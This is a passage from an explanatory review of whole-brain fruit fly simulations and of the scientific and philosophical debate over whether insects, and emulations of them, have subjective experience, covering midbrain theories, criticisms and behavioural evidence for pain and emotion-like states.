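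The criticism doesn't apply to the 15 pathway tests, which don't involve the odour rule, or to an experiment in which Minnick's team switched off all the turning rules and activated single descending neurons in the body. Activating the left DNa01 neuron turned the fly 116 degrees to the left, and activating the right one turned it 150 degrees to the right, the same directions as in real flies. With shuffled networks, the fly turned left both times. Activating DNa02 on one side had no clear effect.

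Muñoz Arias also tried steering by smell through descending neurons alone, without a rule that compares the two sides. The fly built from the female map reached 5.0 targets and the one built from the male map reached 3.9. Replayed commands did about as well, so neither fly was navigating by its senses.

### Learning to avoid a smell

Minnick and colleagues' fly could also learn, which Shiu's model can't. In a real fly, dopamine released during punishment weakens synapses from Kenyon cells onto some mushroom body output neurons. The team wrote this into the program. While a "reinforcement" signal was on, recently active synapses weakened, but only in six mushroom body regions that take part in learning from punishment.

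Before training, all 20 flies walked to the smell. After six training episodes of six seconds each, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and the flies turned away without reaching the smell. But other flies that received the reinforcement with no smell present also avoided the smell afterwards, and they can't have learned to connect the smell with the reinforcement.

The researchers traced this to the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in the brain. Any smell activated about 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly, and once activity had started, it continued at nearly the same level without any smell. Much of this activity came from one class of excitatory neurons, which in real flies act largely through electrical synapses. The model has no electrical synapses and treats these neurons' chemical synapses as strong excitation. Reducing the output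 of this class to 15% of its original strength lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6% in tests without the body.

With this change, all 20 flies that received the reinforcement alone still walked to the smell, but none of those that received the smell and the reinforcement together did. In separate tests without the body, training on one smell also weakened the response to a second, but only slightly if the two activated different receptors. Real flies generalise in a similar way.

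This improves on models with fixed weights, but the wiring supplied only part of the behaviour. The team chose the 15% to match recordings from flies. The program supplied the reinforcement, not the model's own dopamine neurons, and nothing harmful happened in the arena. The avoidance also depends on how the program reads the mushroom body. When the team added up the spikes of all the output neurons instead of subtracting one group from another, the valence couldn't become negative, and at least 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the smell.

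### Reflexes without a gait

Muñoz Arias's main experiments tested what the two maps can do when their motor neurons drive the body directly. The smell circuits first needed a correction, as in Minnick's study, because without it about 7,900 neurons in BANC kept themselves active.

In all five runs with each map, sugar on the mouthparts made the simulated fly extend its proboscis. Shuffling the neurons' targets across the whole nervous system silenced the motor neuron MN9, and exchanging the synapse counts almost silenced it. But shuffling targets only within cell types left MN9 firing at least as fast as before. The feeding circuit therefore needs connections of the right strength between the right types of neuron, but which individual neurons within a type are connected seems to matter little.

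The legs had a working reflex. When something pushes a fly's leg joint, sensors in the leg activate the muscles that resist. In the simulation, a push moved the joint 27% less in the male map and 12% less in the female map than with the motor neurons disconnected. In later tests with more realistic actuators, the reflex was stronger in the real network than in every null network made by shuffling partners within cell types or exchanging synapse counts. It also persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the virtual muscles, which included replacing them with electric motors. But the reflex depends on a guess about how fast the leg's sensors can fire. It appeared when the limit was 200 times a second and disappeared when it was 100.

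Neither fly could stand. Their bodies stayed 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres off the ground, the height of a limp fly, when they should have been 1.1 to 1.5 millimetres up. The legs made some stepping movements, and the front pair often alternated properly, but the six legs never coordinated and the flies tipped over. To make them walk, Muñoz Arias had to add NeuroMechFly's ready-made controller and use three types of descending neuron to set the flies' speed and direction.

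This is surprising, because the nerve cord does seem to contain a circuit for the rhythm of walking. Pugliese and colleagues had found one by simulating connectomes of the cord, in work that appeared in Nature in 2026. Their model has no spikes. Each neuron has a firing rate $r$ that changes smoothly:

$$\tau_r \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \max\!\left(r_{\max}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a}{r_{\max}}(I + Wr - \theta)\right),\, 0\right)$$

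Here $I$ is a steady command from the brain, $Wr$ is the input from other neurons, $\theta$ is a threshold, $a$ sets how strongly the neuron responds, and $r_{\max}$ is its highest rate. When Muñoz Arias ran this model on the two newer maps, an average of 5.25 of the six leg circuits in the male and 3 in the female produced a rhythm of 11 to 14 cycles a second. With Shiu's spiking neurons, a rhythm appeared in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. Whether the same wiring produces a rhythm can therefore depend on the equation used for each neuron.

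At the command level chosen for comparison with the null networks, 4.75 leg circuits oscillated in each real map. Shuffling within cell types cut this to between 0 and 2.75, but if the shuffle also kept each neuron's targets in the same leg segment, the range was 1.25 to 5.25, which includes the real value. Exchanging synapse counts almost eliminated the rhythm. Walking also requires coordination between the legs, and even the rate model failed to coordinate all six. Muñoz Arias suggests the cause may be synaptic strengths that the counts don't capture, missing neuromodulators and electrical synapses, or an inaccurate simulated body.

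Flight followed a similar pattern. Spikes in the motor neurons were enough to keep the wings beating, and certain descending neurons controlled the wings' power and turned the fly to one side. But in free flight, the fly tipped past 45 degrees in less than a third of a second. Simulated halteres, the organs that sense rotation in flight, sent signals that opposed a roll but didn't correct one in free flight. The fly stayed in the air only with flybody's trained flight controller, which the connectome could then steer.

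The two maps did not always give the same result. In the male map, an approaching disc activated the escape neurons on the correct side, but in the female map it never produced a take-off signal. Minnick and colleagues had easily activated the female's giant fibre by stimulating its visual neurons directly. The data are probably at fault, because much of the female's left visual system has no cell types assigned. In both studies, the signal from sugar on the feet didn't reach MN9 in the female map. Muñoz Arias found the same in the male, although real flies extend the proboscis when they step in sugar. Eon's fly ate after its feet touched virtual sugar, so Eon's programmers probably supplied that link.

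Muñoz Arias describes two other related preprints from 2026: Amandeep's *Hierarchy of wiring specificity*, which runs both maps in walking bodies with several grades of null network, and Aldunate Rodríguez's *Embodied whole-CNS emulation of Drosophila melanogaster*, which lists which behaviours do and don't emerge from the male map.

### What comes from the wiring

The table combines the results of Minnick and colleagues with those of Muñoz Arias. A response is labelled "from the wiring" if the connectome produced it with a standard model neuron and simple sensors and actuators, without a controller or rule written for that behaviour.

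| Behaviour | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | From the wiring | Both maps, though the strength of the response varies widely |
| Suppressing that response to a bitter taste | From the wiring | Female map, without a body |
| Resisting a push on a leg | From the wiring | Both maps, if the leg's sensors can fire fast enough |
| Activating escape neurons when an object approaches | From the wiring | Male map from images; female map only with direct stimulation of visual neurons |
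| Activating the jump muscle's motor neuron | Needs added parts | Hand-placed connections in place of electrical synapses |
| Stepping rhythm within a leg | Needs added parts | A model neuron without spikes and a steady command |
| Walking on six legs | Needs added parts | A ready-made gait controller |
| Walking towards a distant smell | Needs added parts | A rule that compares the smell on the left and right |
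| Learning to avoid a smell | Needs added parts | A learning rule, an outside reinforcement signal and one weakened class of synapse |
| Stable flight | Needs added parts | A trained flight controller |
| Standing upright on its own | Absent | The body stays at the height of a limp fly |
| Extending the proboscis to sugar on the feet | Absent | Both maps |
| Correcting a disturbance in flight with the halteres | Absent | Both maps |

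## Why do some scientists think insect brains support experience?

The best-known argument that insects have experiences starts from people and other mammals that lack most of their cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. If these mammals have experiences, an older and simpler part of the brain may be enough for experience, and insects may have something that does the same job.

### Experience without a cortex

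Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argued that the upper brainstem, especially the midbrain, makes people conscious, while the cortex supplies much of what they are conscious of. Few neuroscientists in the 2000s would have objected to calling the cortex the organ of consciousness, but Merker thought they had settled on this too early.

He built on the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who in 1954 reviewed 750 operations for epilepsy. The patients were under local anaesthetic and stayed conscious while the surgeons talked to them and removed large pieces of their cortex. Over the years, electrical probes accidentally set off every kind of seizure except absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on, often unaware of the gap. Penfield and Jasper suspected that these seizures, which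 can consist of little more than a lapse of consciousness, start in the upper brainstem.

Merker proposes that consciousness depends on the upper brainstem, an old part of the brain, because of how it makes decisions. A moving animal has to settle what it needs, what to aim for and what to do next, and each choice depends on the other two. Merker thinks the upper brainstem settles all three together, using a running simulation that places the body inside a model of the world, with a point of view at the centre. In his account, only what enters this simulation is conscious. Breathing usually goes unnoticed because it requires no decision, but someone with a blocked airway has to act at once and feels a powerful sense of suffocation.

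Experiments on rats and cats fit this account. A casual observer would not notice anything wrong with a caged rat that had its cortex removed. Such rats groom, swim, play, mate and defend themselves, and do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can still raise pups. Cats without a cortex find their way by sight and touch, and can learn to tell two visual patterns apart in a maze.

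The human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly. Most of their cortex is missing from birth, for example because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classed these children as vegetative. Aleman and Merker point out in *Consciousness without cortex* (2014) that this label rests largely on the assumption that nobody can be conscious without a cortex. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four children with the condition and judged all four to be conscious.

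Merker read more than 26,000 messages from an online group of parents and carers, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled, laughed and fussed, preferred certain toys and tunes, and reacted differently to people they knew. Some could work a favourite toy with a switch. They also had absence seizures, which one parent described as "off talking with the angels". If these children can lose consciousness in a seizure, they are presumably conscious the rest of the time.

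Most of the children have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. But they generally hear better than they see, even though the auditory cortex rarely survives and the visual cortex often does. Their brainstem pathways for hearing are intact.

The main reply is that these children and animals may be awake and responsive without experiencing anything. The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* accepts that the children sleep and wake, show emotions and have preferences, but notes that they can't describe an experience. Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues, in a commentary printed with Merker's article, doubt that the midbrain could contribute much to experience. Its visual neurons respond to movement and to things appearing or disappearing, but barely distinguish one object from another. Aboitiz's group would credit the midbrain with a primitive form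 of consciousness that comes before attention, but thinks consciousness of objects needs the forebrain.

Adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides also typically end up in a vegetative state. Merker argues that this happens because the damage disrupts brainstem circuits that have adapted to receiving signals from the cortex. He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory harder to test on adults.

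The forum post *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* points out that if rats behave almost normally without a cortex, then either the midbrain is enough for experience or such behavior is poor evidence of it. The post infers that consciousness is either confined to primates or fairly widespread. The case for insect experience depends heavily on which of these is right.

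### From the midbrain to the insect brain

The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein extended the theory to insects. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue as follows:

1. The vertebrate midbrain, with the structures around it, builds one integrated model of the moving animal in its surroundings.
2. Such a model is enough for subjective experience.
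3. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
4. Therefore, insects have the capacity for subjective experience.

The first premise is the least controversial. The superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain, combines what an animal sees, hears and touches with information about how its eyes and body are moving. Neighbouring structures track hunger and other needs, and possible actions compete for control of the body.

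The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Besides Merker's evidence, Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, cite research on anaesthesia. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and activity returns there as people wake up. Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, thinks they overrate this evidence, since one of the studies they rely on found that waking up requires "minimal cortical activity". Klein and Barron (2016) reply to their critics in *Insect consciousness*, where they stress the word "minimal" and point out that the study found little activity outside one region, the anterior cingulate cortex. But because the study still found some cortical activity, it can't show what would happen without any.

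A more basic problem is that anaesthesia and brain damage can show only that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. A computer stops when its power supply fails, even though the power supply doesn't compute anything. The only evidence that the midbrain is sufficient comes from the animals and children without a cortex. Klein and Barron endorse that evidence "cautiously" and say that they don't need it. They allow that the human cortex may have taken over jobs that the midbrain does in other animals. If so, humans provide much less support for the second premise.

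For the third premise, they match each job in the vertebrate system to a part of the insect brain:

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Signalling hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus and nearby clusters | Small groups of modulatory neurons |
| Learning what things are worth | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
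| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the large region that connects the others |

In 2007, Merker excluded insects. He accepted an older view that an insect's brain mainly collects sensory signals, while clusters of neurons along the body choose its actions. Klein and Barron call this view outdated because a small, chemically specific lesion near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start moving of its own accord. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker largely agreed and called the middle of the insect brain a plausible candidate.

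Klein and Barron argue that whether a brain supports experience depends on its organisation, not its number of neurons, as long as it has enough to do the job. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. One part of the human reward system is larger than a whole bee brain, but bees do something similar with a few neurons. Merker adds that about 164,000 picture elements would be enough for everything a person sees with one eye in black and white. A fly has roughly that many neurons in its whole nervous system, so it couldn't use them all for a picture, but a much coarser picture could be enough.

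The argument works equally well whether the similar systems in insects and vertebrates share an origin or evolved separately. Some biologists think the central complex shares an origin with the vertebrate basal ganglia. Crustaceans and arachnids also have central complexes, so the structure probably dates back to the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago.

### The fly's compass

The central complex is best known for keeping track of which way an insect is facing. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman fixed a fly's head in place, let the fly walk on a floating ball and surrounded it with a display that moved as it turned. They used a microscope to watch a set of neurons whose branches form a ring. Activity was concentrated in one part of the ring, and this "bump" moved round as the fly turned, travelling about a quarter of the way for a 90-degree turn.

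The bump can follow a landmark, but it also keeps moving as the fly turns in the dark, when the fly has only its own movements to go by. Errors then build up. If the fly's brain underestimates each turn by 10%, a 90-degree turn moves the bump by only 81 degrees, and the compass stays 9 degrees off until the fly sees something familiar. The signal therefore represents the fly's relation to its surroundings, not just what its eyes are currently receiving.

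A moving animal also has to work out which changes in its senses it caused. The scene slides left across a fly's eyes both when the fly turns right and when a gust of wind spins it to the right. The fly's brain separates the two by using a copy of its motor command, known as an efference copy, to cancel the visual motion that the turn should produce, so any motion left over came from outside. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues discuss this mechanism in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* as part of the distinction between self and other.

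In *Phenomenal interface theory*, the latest version of their argument, Klein and Barron (2025) describe the result as a representation of the world "from here". It doesn't require the fly to have a concept of itself or a detailed three-dimensional picture. The mushroom bodies then add information about what is good or bad for the fly. A smell that a fly associates with food attracts it only when it is hungry, and what the fly has learned about an object affects whether the central complex steers towards it or away. The heading signal alone would be little evidence of experience, since a phone can also detect which way it is pointing. The claim is about the whole system, in which direction, memory and need together determine what the insect does.

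This version also bears on sentience, because it includes things being good or bad for the animal. Klein and Barron think it obvious that insects feel pain in the basic sense of a sensation that protects the body, like hunger or thirst. This is much easier to conclude if one already accepts that insects feel anything. Klein and Barron expect insect experience to be less rich than human experience, according to the World Economic Forum's popular account, *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (2016).

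### Why jellyfish and worms don't qualify

Klein and Barron argue that all plants and many animals lack experience. A box jellyfish, for example, hunts using eyes with lenses, but it has no centre where the signals come together. Each sense organ acts on the nearby nerves and muscles, and the combined effect steers the animal. The jellyfish can therefore chase prey without any part of it representing its whole body and location.

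*C. elegans* has a centralised nervous system that combines several senses with signals about its internal state, and it can learn. According to Klein and Barron, however, it cannot represent where things are, including itself. A hungry ant or bee will return to a place where it once found food, but hungry worms move faster and spread out at random. The worm's neurons produce movements in response to present conditions, and they consider this too little for experience.

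The claim that worms have no spatial senses is too strong. When a worm steers by smell, its RIA neurons factor in its own head movements, much as an efference copy does. But they only guide which way the worm bends at that moment, which is much simpler than remembering a location.

In 2025 Klein and Barron gave a different reason, which relies less on space. They now call the integrated system a "phenomenal interface", and describe it as a transformation $\pi$ that turns what an animal senses, needs and remembers into a set of options:

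$$\pi(\text{senses}, \text{needs}, \text{memory}) = \{(a_1, \mathbf{Q}_1),\ (a_2, \mathbf{Q}_2), \ldots\}$$

Each $a$ is a possible action, and each $\mathbf{Q}$ is a list of its expected benefits, with one entry per need. The animal has to compare the lists without just adding up the entries. Suppose a bee can visit a patch of flowers that is rich but dangerous (10 for food and 0 for safety), one that is poor but safe (0 and 10), or one that is middling in both (4 and 4). If the bee gives food a weight $w$ and safety a weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the bee will never choose the middling patch, whatever the weights. But a bee that needs some food and some safety to survive should go there.

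Klein and Barron argue that in *C. elegans*, drives such as hunger run side by side and inhibit one another, which amounts to this kind of weighting. They see no sign that the worm first translates its needs into common terms. Researchers could test this claim by checking whether worms reliably choose such compromises, which would count against it. If the worm does no such translation, then on this theory neither it nor a perfect emulation of it has any experience.

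### Has experience been redefined?

The biologist Shelley Adamo objected that Barron and Klein had redefined subjective experience. If the phrase means having a model of the world from one's own position, insects may well have it, but that doesn't settle whether they feel anything. The philosopher Hill (2016) also found it unclear what they meant. *Insect thoughts*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, suggests that Barron and Klein were looking for feeling but instead found access consciousness, which means that information is available to guide decisions.

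Klein and Barron reply that they mean subjective experience in Nagel's sense, and that the integrated model is their hypothesis about what produces experience, not a definition of it. They admit that nobody can yet explain why such a model should feel like anything, but expect the gap to close as science develops better concepts. They also reject the idea that their opponents' view should be accepted by default. Psychologists have long warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by a "higher" process when a lower one will do, but that rule applies here only if experience is a higher process, which it isn't if it is ancient and widespread.

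By 2025 Klein and Barron openly said that they start by assuming that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who assumed that chromosomes had something to do with inheritance and used this to explain why some traits are inherited together, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carry genes. The comparison answers the charge of redefinition, but Morgan could count the offspring and see whether the traits went together. Overgaard (2021) points out in *Insect Consciousness* that no such empirical method exists for experience in insects. Someone who rejects the second premise will therefore find little in the neuroscience of insects to change their mind.

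The neuroscientist Brian Key and colleagues make the related objection that a likeness between an insect's brain and a midbrain shows nothing about feeling unless the midbrain itself produces feeling. Key (2016) proposes instead that, to feel, a nervous system must at least contain networks that observe its own sensory processing and form representations of it. Klein and Barron suspect that such an observer would be a smaller brain inside the brain, which would itself need explaining. If Key means only networks that summarise sensory signals or feed back into earlier stages, insects have both. Key's requirement is therefore too vague to exclude insects, but its vagueness doesn't help establish that the midbrain produces feeling. Both sides agree that they need much more detailed analyses of what different brains compute, and Klein and Barron expect connectomes and computer models to provide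 them.

The biophysicist Hans van Hateren accepts the likeness but thinks it shows only that insects are sophisticated agents. He suggests that experience may also require social bonding, which insects presumably lack. Klein and Barron are wary of making social life a condition for experience.

### If an insect, why not a robot?

Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, extended the comparison to robots, whose controllers can also hold a model of the robot's body and surroundings and use it to choose movements. If such a model is enough for experience, some robots should already have experiences, which hardly anyone believes. Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, says this kind of argument is common among people who regard insects as "natural zombies", clever animals with no experiences. They grant that insects do impressive things,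 but say that engineers could build a robot to do the same and nobody would think it was conscious.

Cruse and Schilling also question whether insects need an integrated model to navigate, since several simpler mechanisms might together be enough. Klein and Barron had tried to allow for this by using "model" in an undemanding sense, in which an insect doesn't have to store a map as long as it keeps combining the different kinds of information while it moves.

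Adamo asked what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron answered that a reflex only withdraws a leg, whereas an animal in pain can weigh the injury against other needs and decide what to do. But a robot could also weigh a damage signal against a low battery, so their answer explains why such a signal is useful but not why it would be felt.

The objection about robots matters most for simulated flies. If performing the right function is enough for experience, a program that did everything the central complex and its partners do would have experience too. If it isn't enough, perhaps because experience also requires living cells, that would rule out robots and programs. But it would also weaken the inference to insects, which relies on insect brains performing the same function as midbrains. The inference would keep some force, because flies share both the function and living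 cells with humans, while robots share at most the function. But Barron and Klein would need a further argument that insect cells contain whatever robots lack, and their case so far is entirely about function.

Klein and Barron originally said that, as far as they knew, all existing artefacts fell below the line. Their 2025 paper tries to explain why. They now say that how a system solves the problem matters, not just whether it does. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a room and track its own position, but that description is so general that it leaves out $\pi$, the particular transformation that brains perform. Similarly, artificial networks trained by reinforcement learning choose actions by their expected value, but in most of them signals run in one direction, while in brains they also loop back. Klein and Barron leave open whether any non-biological system performs $\pi$. They think the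 right description of $\pi$ will almost certainly be in terms of information processing, so the theory doesn't limit experience to living things.

This would avoid the dilemma, but nobody knows what $\pi$ is. A description of it has to cover both a human midbrain and a fly's central complex, whose circuits are very different, and still exclude the vacuum cleaner. Until someone provides one, a critic can fairly suspect that Klein and Barron are drawing the line to match their intuitions. They would find it much harder to exclude a faithful emulation of a fly's brain, because the emulation would solve the problem in the same way as the fly.

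### What other theories imply about insects

If experience requires a mammalian cortex, insects don't have experience, however they behave. But some scientists who emphasise the cortex don't require that specific anatomy. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, agreed with Merker that researchers should look for matching functions, but held that consciousness appeared with complex interactions like those between the cortex and the thalamus, a hub beneath it. On this view, an insect could have experience if its brain had equivalent interactions, but matching the functions of the midbrain wouldn't be enough.

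According to higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if the animal also represents itself as having that perception. A fly could detect sugar, want it and walk to it without meeting this condition. Most insects probably don't meet it, though it is hard to be sure. Bees will skip a difficult choice as if they knew they were uncertain, but Klein and Barron concede that a simpler rule would produce the same behaviour. Human babies may not meet the condition either, and few people want to deny that babies have experience, which is one reason to doubt that the condition is necessary.

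Global workspace theory is harder to apply. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so that memory, planning and movement can all use it. The theory's supporters usually locate the workspace in the cortex, but its definition doesn't mention a cortex. Klein and Barron had assumed that insects couldn't meet the theory's requirements, until a commentary by the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan persuaded them that it had points in common with their own approach. An insect's brain combines information about direction, hunger and past rewards, and this influences what the insect does. But the theory doesn't specify how many systems have to receive the information, or how flexibly they have to use it, for this to count as a broadcast.

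Integrated information theory is the most permissive of the well-known theories of consciousness. It ties consciousness to how far a system forms an integrated whole, and Klein and Barron take it to imply that any reasonably complex system, including an insect, has experience. They are wary of this support because they think it matters what a brain integrates, and nematodes integrate information too.

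Because the answer depends heavily on which theory one accepts, some researchers prefer to collect signs of experience without choosing a theory. Chittka and colleagues review work on emotion-like states, attention, prediction and sleep in insects. They conclude that certainty is impossible, but that it is increasingly probable that insects have experiences. Klein and Barron accept this approach for deciding which animals are conscious, but think it will always feel incomplete without an account of how a brain produces experience.

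Merker has suggested two ways to test the midbrain theory on insects. Physiologists could check whether the signals that meet in the middle of the insect brain share one set of coordinates centred on the animal, as the theory requires. They could also look for an insect version of absence seizures, in which an insect that was still awake would temporarily lose its flexible, spontaneous behaviour and continue only with automatic movements. Merker thinks finding such seizures would be about as close to demonstrating experience in an insect as an outside observer could get. A sceptic could still say that the insect had lost only its flexibility, not experience.

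## What does the behaviour of flies and worms tell us about their experience?

A fly can't tell anyone that something hurts, and almost anything it does could have a cause that involves no feeling. Researchers therefore look for several markers, which are features or behaviours that accompany feeling in humans and other mammals, and ask whether feeling best explains all of them together. According to an article from LSE (2023), the more markers an animal shows, the more likely it is to be sentient, provided that researchers look for the same ones in every animal.

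The method works best when the markers are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that flies feel pain, or odds of 1 to 9, then learns that flies show three markers, each twice as common among animals that feel pain as among animals that don't. If the markers are independent, each one doubles the odds, which rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If a single reflex circuit produces all three, the second and third add nothing, and the probability is only 18%. Nobody can measure how much more common a marker is among animals that feel pain without already knowing which animals those are, so the method can show that a case is getting stronger, but any exact probability is partly a guess.

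### Eight criteria

In 2020 the UK government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, used eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are sensory neurons that detect damage or the threat of it.
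2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change its responses to harm.
5. It trades off a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly when injured or threatened.
7. It learns associations, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it behaves as though it values a painkiller or anaesthetic.

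No single criterion is meant to be conclusive. The team called the evidence "substantial" if they were confident that an animal met at least three criteria, "strong" for five and "very strong" for seven. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five, and UK law now recognises both as sentient.

Birch then worked with Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and others on a 2022 review that applied the criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did cockroaches and termites, according to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*. Flies therefore met more criteria than crabs. Most of the other adult insects, including bees, met three or four. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but there was hardly any research on many combinations of insect and criterion. Bees do at least as well as flies on tests of learning, so they probably scored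 lower because scientists have studied pain in flies more.

The scores also count some evidence more than once. An animal that meets the third criterion must also meet the first two, so anatomy alone is enough for the label "substantial evidence". In a foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton raised a similar question about the two criteria that involve painkillers. A fly's score of six out of eight is therefore weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

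### Fear-like and depression-like states

In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (2015), William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues at Caltech tested whether flies flee from shadows purely by reflex. They repeatedly passed a dark paddle over flies in an enclosed arena. With more passes, the flies ran faster and hopped more, and they sometimes froze. The paddle also scattered feeding flies, which took longer to return to the food after more passes.

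The researchers could model this with an internal state that each shadow raises and that then fades. In the simplest version, each shadow adds 1 to the state $S$, which otherwise decays with a time constant $\tau$, and the fly returns to its food when $S$ drops below a threshold $\theta$. If the last shadow leaves the state at $S_0$, the delay is

$$T = \tau \ln\frac{S_0}{\theta}$$

With illustrative values of one shadow a second, a time constant of 10 seconds and a threshold of 0.5, a fly would stay away for 7 seconds after one shadow and 26 seconds after ten. So one decaying number can make a response both persist and grow with the threat, and the input to each neuron in Shiu's brain model fades by the same rule. Few people would think that such a number feels afraid. But human fear also builds up and fades, so the success of the one-number model doesn't show that the fly's state is unfelt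 either.

Anderson and his colleagues chose to study what they call emotion primitives, properties such as persistence that emotions share whether or not anyone feels them. In Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, Gibson says the work "cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings". *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, a November 2026 study of flies exploring a small open arena, includes the same warning. There is also an evolutionary reason to expect lasting responses without assuming feeling. *Animal emotion* points out that they are useful wherever one threat makes another more likely.

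Flies can also enter states that resemble despair. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a review from September 2026, describes experiments in which some flies could control heat or electric shocks through their behaviour and others could not. The flies without control gradually walked less, paused more and stopped trying to escape, and these changes lasted after the stress ended. But Chittka and colleagues note that researchers have produced the same "learned helplessness" in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. Learned helplessness doesn't require a brain, so by itself it is poor evidence of misery.

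Another experiment in the 2026 review is harder to dismiss. After prolonged shaking, flies walked and courted less and responded less to sweetness, but they still moved towards light as usual, so they weren't just tired. Their serotonin and dopamine levels had fallen, and antidepressants reversed the changes. One could say that shaking depleted the chemicals that drive voluntary behaviour and the drugs restored them. That explains what the flies did, but a similar explanation of depressed people's behaviour would leave out how they feel.

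### After losing a leg

In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) amputated the right middle leg of week-old flies and later put the flies on a gradually heated surface. Uninjured flies jumped about three times a minute at 42°C but hardly at all at 38°C. Injured flies also jumped at 38°C. This hypersensitivity was absent for the first two days, appeared by the fifth, peaked at about a week and was still there after three weeks. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) adapted the method and again found that amputation led flies to jump at 38°C.

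Khuong's team traced the change to the ventral nerve cord. Damage to the leg's sensory neurons killed about 40% of the inhibitory neurons in the part of the cord the team examined most closely, which weakened the inhibition of the escape response. Injured flies didn't become hypersensitive if the researchers kept those neurons alive. Weakening the inhibition of the heat-sensing neurons made even uninjured flies jump at 38°C.

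This explains the jumping well without mentioning pain. But a similar loss of inhibition occurs in rodents and people with long-term nerve pain, so the mechanism is also compatible with pain. The brain's contribution matters too. The number of inhibitory neurons in the fly's brain didn't change, and the 2022 review *Descending control of nociception in insects?* found that nobody knew whether the brain influences this kind of sensitisation in insects. Khuong's team did find that the brain was necessary for the escape response they recorded when they stimulated a leg electrically. A more direct test would be whether an injured fly seeks out a painkiller. Injured octopuses prefer a chamber where they have received an anaesthetic, but researchers have barely tried such tests with insects.

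Entomologists used to think that insects don't feel pain, because insects often ignore severe injuries. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) quotes a 1984 review describing a locust that ate while a mantis was eating it, and insects that walk on a crushed foot without limping. Khuong's flies were similar in one respect, since they moved at normal speed after losing a leg. These observations are good evidence that insects lack some of mammals' pain responses. But insects might still feel pain from heat, which V. B. Wigglesworth, one of the older sceptics, considered the clearest example.

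### Sleep and isolation

People are usually conscious when awake or dreaming and unconscious in deep, dreamless sleep, so sleep allows a comparison within a single animal. Bruno van Swinderen's group has found two kinds of sleep in fruit flies. In quiet sleep, overall brain activity falls, and the brain clears waste and repairs itself. In active sleep, researchers have recorded rhythmic activity, some of it from the central complex, and different groups of neurons take part. Human brains are also active in REM sleep, when most dreams occur.

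Van Swinderen and his colleagues suggest that active sleep tunes the brain's predictions about the world. If so, it would be useful to a fly whether or not the fly experiences anything. The likeness to REM sleep is weak evidence that flies dream, because researchers know about human dreams mainly from what people describe after waking, and flies can't describe anything. Stronger evidence would require finding a pattern of activity that distinguishes dreaming from other brain activity in humans, then looking for it in flies.

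In 2021 Wanhe Li, Michael Young and colleagues at Rockefeller University reported that flies kept alone for a week slept less and ate more than flies kept in groups. They also found that isolation produced signs of starvation in the flies' brains. The brain might use contact with other flies to regulate hunger and sleep, much as it uses daylight to set its clock, without the fly feeling lonely. This experiment probably adds less to the case that flies feel anything than the other fly experiments here, because it shows only that company affects sleep and eating.

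### Distraction and hot feeders

People seem to need awareness for some kinds of learning, such as linking a tone to a puff of air to the eye that comes a second later, after a silent gap. Birch describes a 2022 experiment in which Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed that fruit flies can learn across such a gap with visual signals, and that a distraction during the gap disrupted the learning. Learning across the gap used a different mechanism from learning without one, so it wasn't just a slower version of ordinary conditioning.

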